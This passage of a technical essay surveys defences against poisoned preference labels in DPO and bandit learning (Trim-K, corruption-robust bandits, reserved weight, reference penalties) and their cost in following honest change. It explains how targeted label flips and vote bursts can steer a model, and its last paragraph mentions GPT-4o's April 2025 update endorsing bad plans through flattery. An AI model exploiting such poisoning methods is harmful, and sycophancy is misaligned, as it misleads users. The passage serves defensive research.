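Let N be the number of comparisons, S the total score of those removed, and δ the highest score among those that remain. For log-linear DPO, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient on the attacked and trimmed data differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term allows for the honest information lost by trimming, and the second for an attack on what remains.

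This bound doesn't by itself show that trimming helps. In ordinary DPO, K reversals shift the gradient by at most S/N, and the Trim-K bound contains that same S/N plus two more terms. Trimming helps when the removed comparisons push the gradient in much the same direction as the others, because removing them then changes the gradient much less than the bound allows.

A milder version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every comparison but reduces the weight of the K highest-scoring ones. In the main experiment, the top comparison kept about 9 per cent of its weight, and the share kept rose smoothly to almost 100 per cent at rank K.

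That experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, with 30 per cent of the labels reversed as a stress test. The researchers trained a simple model on fixed text features, not a full language model. They measured how much its choices among 100 candidate responses differed from those of a model trained on clean data. Some versions added a penalty for moving the model's parameters away from the reference.

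| Method | Random reversals | Highest-scoring labels reversed | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random label noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Lower figures are better. Trim-K did very well when the attacker reversed exactly the labels that it removes. The targeted attacker chose labels that together pushed the model towards a particular goal, and Trim-K removed only 42 per cent of them. Trimming cut the poisoned share of the data from 30 to about 25 per cent, but it also removed nearly 28,000 clean comparisons, and the result was worse than using no defence. Most of the protection against the targeted attacker came from the penalty. The correction for random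 noise, shown in the last row, was built for honest mistakes. It was the best method against random reversals and the worst against both deliberate attacks.

The defences distort the model even when nobody is attacking. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the model 0.069 away from the ordinary result, and trimming 30 per cent of the comparisons moved it 0.018. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples from three datasets: the original one, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO on all three when 20 or 30 per cent of labels were reversed, but did worse on all three when 5 per cent were, because the defence distorted the model more than the attack did.

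The developer also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. The researchers tried choosing K by comparing each result with a model trained on clean data, which a developer under attack wouldn't have. Even with that help, the best setting for Trim-K without the penalty was K = 0 in eight of nine runs.

None of these tests weighted comparisons by age. Including the recency discount in the scores would make Trim-K remove mostly new data. Suppose each step adds 100 comparisons, all with equal feature differences, and K is 900. Trim-K would remove the newest nine steps, and the rest would keep the relative weights they had nine steps earlier, so the filter would delay the effect of new data by nine steps. It would at first remove a burst of 800 extra comparisons, because the newest step would then hold exactly 900. Nine steps later, Trim-K would remove only newer data,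 and the burst would count in full.

Ranking comparisons by their undiscounted scores would avoid the delay. But an attacker would then concentrate on recent labels, which carry the most weight, while the filter removed old and new ones alike. Trimming a fixed proportion of the comparisons from each step seems a better compromise, though it still discards honest ones each time. These points follow from the scoring formula, and no experiment has checked them.

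### Defending a learner that keeps asking

Trim-K works on a stored dataset. For a learner that collects comparisons as it goes, Yang and colleagues (the 2025 study of attacks on online training) propose a different defence. The learner compares a course of action with a fixed standard one m times and records p, the share of answers in its favour. If attackers may have reversed up to C of those answers, the learner replaces p with

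p + [C/(C + m)] × (1 − p)

With m = 100 and C = 20, a share of 40 per cent rises to 50 per cent, and a share of 10 per cent rises to 25 per cent. Low scores rise most because attackers may have caused them, so the learner keeps trying options it would otherwise drop. The order of the options stays the same.

The paper proves that the learner still finds a nearly optimal course of action if it knows C and asks enough questions. When C is large, the number of questions must grow in proportion to C. No method can protect a learner from an attacker who can change every answer.

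In a simulated grid, the defended learner chose the best move in 97.72 per cent of trials, the same as an undefended learner that nobody attacked. But the attack was very weak. With the paper's settings, its formulas require about 8 trillion simulated answers for each move the learner has to assess, and the attacker reverses about 1.4 million of them, or one in 5.7 million. At those settings, the theorem holds only if no more than about six answers in ten million are reversed, so it gives no guarantee against a group that supplies even 1 per cent of the votes.

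Real users seldom answer the same question many times. The method in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) needs only one comparison per attempt. It gives less weight to comparisons involving features it has little data on, because a single false label can shift those estimates the most. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so a false label can't raise its own weight.

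The extra loss still grows in proportion to C, and the developer still has to supply C. The loss also depends on the learner's objective. If the objective is based on the worst tenth of outcomes instead of the average, to guard against rare disasters, the extra loss from false labels is ten times as large, while the ordinary loss from learning is only about three times as large. The weighting makes it harder for a developer to keep up with users, because honest feedback on a new subject also involves unfamiliar features and would count for less.

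### Why resisting attackers conflicts with following change

Bandit theory helps explain why defences so often need an attack budget. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) considers a learner whose rewards follow a fixed pattern, except that an attacker can change them by up to C in total. Its examples include fake reviews and click fraud. An efficient learner tries each option a few times and then abandons those that look poor, so an attacker who corrupts those few trials can make it abandon the best option permanently.

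One defence is to run several learners at once. The fastest soon settles on an option but is easy to mislead. Slower ones receive only a random fraction of the trials, and therefore a similar fraction of the corruption, and they can overrule the faster ones. Random panels protect preference data in a similar way. The combined learner doesn't need to know the total amount of corruption, but the guaranteed limit on its loss rises in proportion to that amount. A learner provably can't avoid this without doing worse on clean data.

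The guarantee weakens further if the attacker can see each choice before altering the reward. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. They found that the attack adds a loss roughly proportional to the budget C if the learner knows C, and that their method adds a further C² if it doesn't. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, report a similar gap for bandits with K separate options, with a penalty of order KC when the budget is known and KC² when it is unknown. Ignoring constants, the penalties for ten options and C = 100 are 1,000 and 100,000.

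Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that good performance on clean data limits robustness. If a learner guarantees a total loss of at most R when nobody attacks, an attacker with a budget of 2R can, in some problems, make its loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, a good learner's clean loss is around 1,000, so a budget of about 2,000 could be enough to cause this growth. If each change uses one unit of the budget, the attacker would be changing 0.2 per cent of the rounds. As in the bandit attacks described earlier, the attacker needs to falsify only the few trials of options that the learner has rejected.

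Preference training that runs indefinitely is harder to defend, because an attacker who supplies a constant share of the votes can corrupt an ever-growing number of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, prove that if attackers can corrupt a fraction ε of a learner's trials, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of ε, even with unlimited data, because two different situations can produce the same records once the attacker has edited them. The error bound for their most general method is of the order of ε^(1/4). At 1 per cent corruption, that is 0.32 against a theoretical minimum of 0.01, leaving out constants.

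Methods for changing environments make the opposite assumption, that a lasting shift in the data is real, and try to follow it. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that worst-case guarantees are impossible unless the amount of change is limited. These methods therefore assume a limit, such as the variation budget used by Son and colleagues. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves that every learner's worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the cube root of that budget, so eight times as much change doubles the minimum worst-case loss.

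Zhang and colleagues point out that sliding-window methods assume that most of the recent data comes from the present environment, and a coordinated group breaks that assumption. A defence against corruption would resist the group's votes, but it would also resist the same votes from honest users.

A few papers consider both problems together. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) covers click fraud and innocent surges in traffic with one measure, the total distance of the data from a fixed reference pattern. This avoids having to identify which disturbances are hostile, but a lasting honest change also counts as a departure from the pattern, so the method can't follow it. Yang and colleagues, who study bandits whose rewards really change, propose a defence as well as the attacks described earlier. A defence of this kind can allow for some manipulation,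 but the rewards alone don't show how much to allow for.

### What resistance costs in the running example

The simplest way to make a burst attack harder is to lengthen the memory. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 means a burst must be five times as large to have the same effect, but a real change in users' preferences then takes 69 steps instead of 13.5 to hold half the weight. If a step is a week, that is 16 months instead of three. The effects of a successful attack also last five times as long, taking 69 steps to halve.

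The alternatives are to reserve a minimum share of the weight for old data, to penalise departures from a fixed reference model, or to limit the change in each release. The table compares them by counting weighted votes, as in the earlier examples. The last column shows how long B takes to tie with A if honest opinion switches overnight from 70–30 for A to 70–30 for B. Every row except the second uses γ = 0.95.

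| Defence | False comparisons for a burst | Attackers' share for a sustained attack | Steps to follow a real switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 29% | 14 |
| Longer memory, γ = 0.99 | 4,000 | 29% | 69 |
| A quarter of the weight reserved for old data | 1,230 | 38% | 22 |
| Half of the weight reserved for old data | 2,670 | 57% | never |
| Reference favours A by 9 to 1, β = 0.1 | 1,140 | 36% | 20 |
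| Reference favours A by 9 to 1, β = 0.5 | 3,600 | 64% | never |
| A's share may move 2 points per release | 1,270 | 29% | 14 |
| A's share may move 1 point per release | 2,120 | 29% | 20 |

The last two rows assume a release at every step. A limit of 2 points raises the cost of a burst by more than half and doesn't slow the honest switch. With steady volumes and a γ of 0.95, even a complete switch like this lowers A's share by only 2 points in the first step and by less in each later one. A faster fall means the volume of votes has jumped or opinion has swung even further, and either is worth investigating before a release.

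The limit does nothing against a group that acts slowly, because the slow build-up described earlier never moved A's share by more than 0.4 points at a time. A developer also can't set a language model's preferences directly. It would have to measure them on an anchor set, then stop training early or reduce the weight of the newest data to keep the change within the limit. Enforcing a small limit requires a large anchor set.

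Reserved weight and the reference penalty are the only defences in the table that raise the share a sustained attack needs, because they require B to win more than a simple majority of the new votes. With half the weight reserved for old data that favours A by 70 to 30, B needs 70 per cent of the new votes to draw level. This threshold blocks a group with 40 per cent of the votes, but it also blocks an honest public that prefers B by 65 to 35, however long the public keeps voting.

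The penalty protects only what the reference model already favours. On a question where the reference is neutral, the attackers still need 800 votes. If the reference favours B by nine to one, the penalty helps the attackers, who need only about 520 votes at β = 0.1. The protection from reserved data also depends on the quality of that data, because any poison in it becomes permanent.

This protection also covers outdated and mistaken answers. Suppose answer A recommends a drug dose that doctors once considered safe but new evidence shows is too high. With half the weight reserved for old comparisons, the model could keep recommending that dose even after 65 per cent of new votes rejected it. The developer would have to notice the problem and either replace the old comparisons or approve a new reference model, rather than wait for new votes to change the model's answer.

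### Separate memories for separate subjects

A developer can use different memory lengths for different kinds of data. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg, 2026) divides a learner's options into classes, such as breaking news and long-lived favourites. The learner tests each class separately for change and, when it detects a change, discards its history for that class only.

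Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 items, of which ten change 99 times and the rest never change. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the guaranteed limit on loss is about a fifth of the limit for a method that resets everything at each change. For a language model, the equivalent would be a short memory for coding conventions and a long memory for privacy or honesty, perhaps with some reserved weight.

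The method isn't a defence against poisoning. The paper assumes that all changes are settled before learning begins, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reacts to the learner. If false votes triggered the test for change, the learner would discard the earlier honest votes that contradicted them. A developer who borrowed the idea would do better to fix the lengths of the longer memories in advance.

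Someone also has to decide whether each comparison is about style or values, and the boundary isn't always clear. A thumbs-up for a warm, encouraging answer seems to be about tone, so it would go into the short memory. But OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update suggests that ratings like these helped make GPT-4o endorse bad plans.
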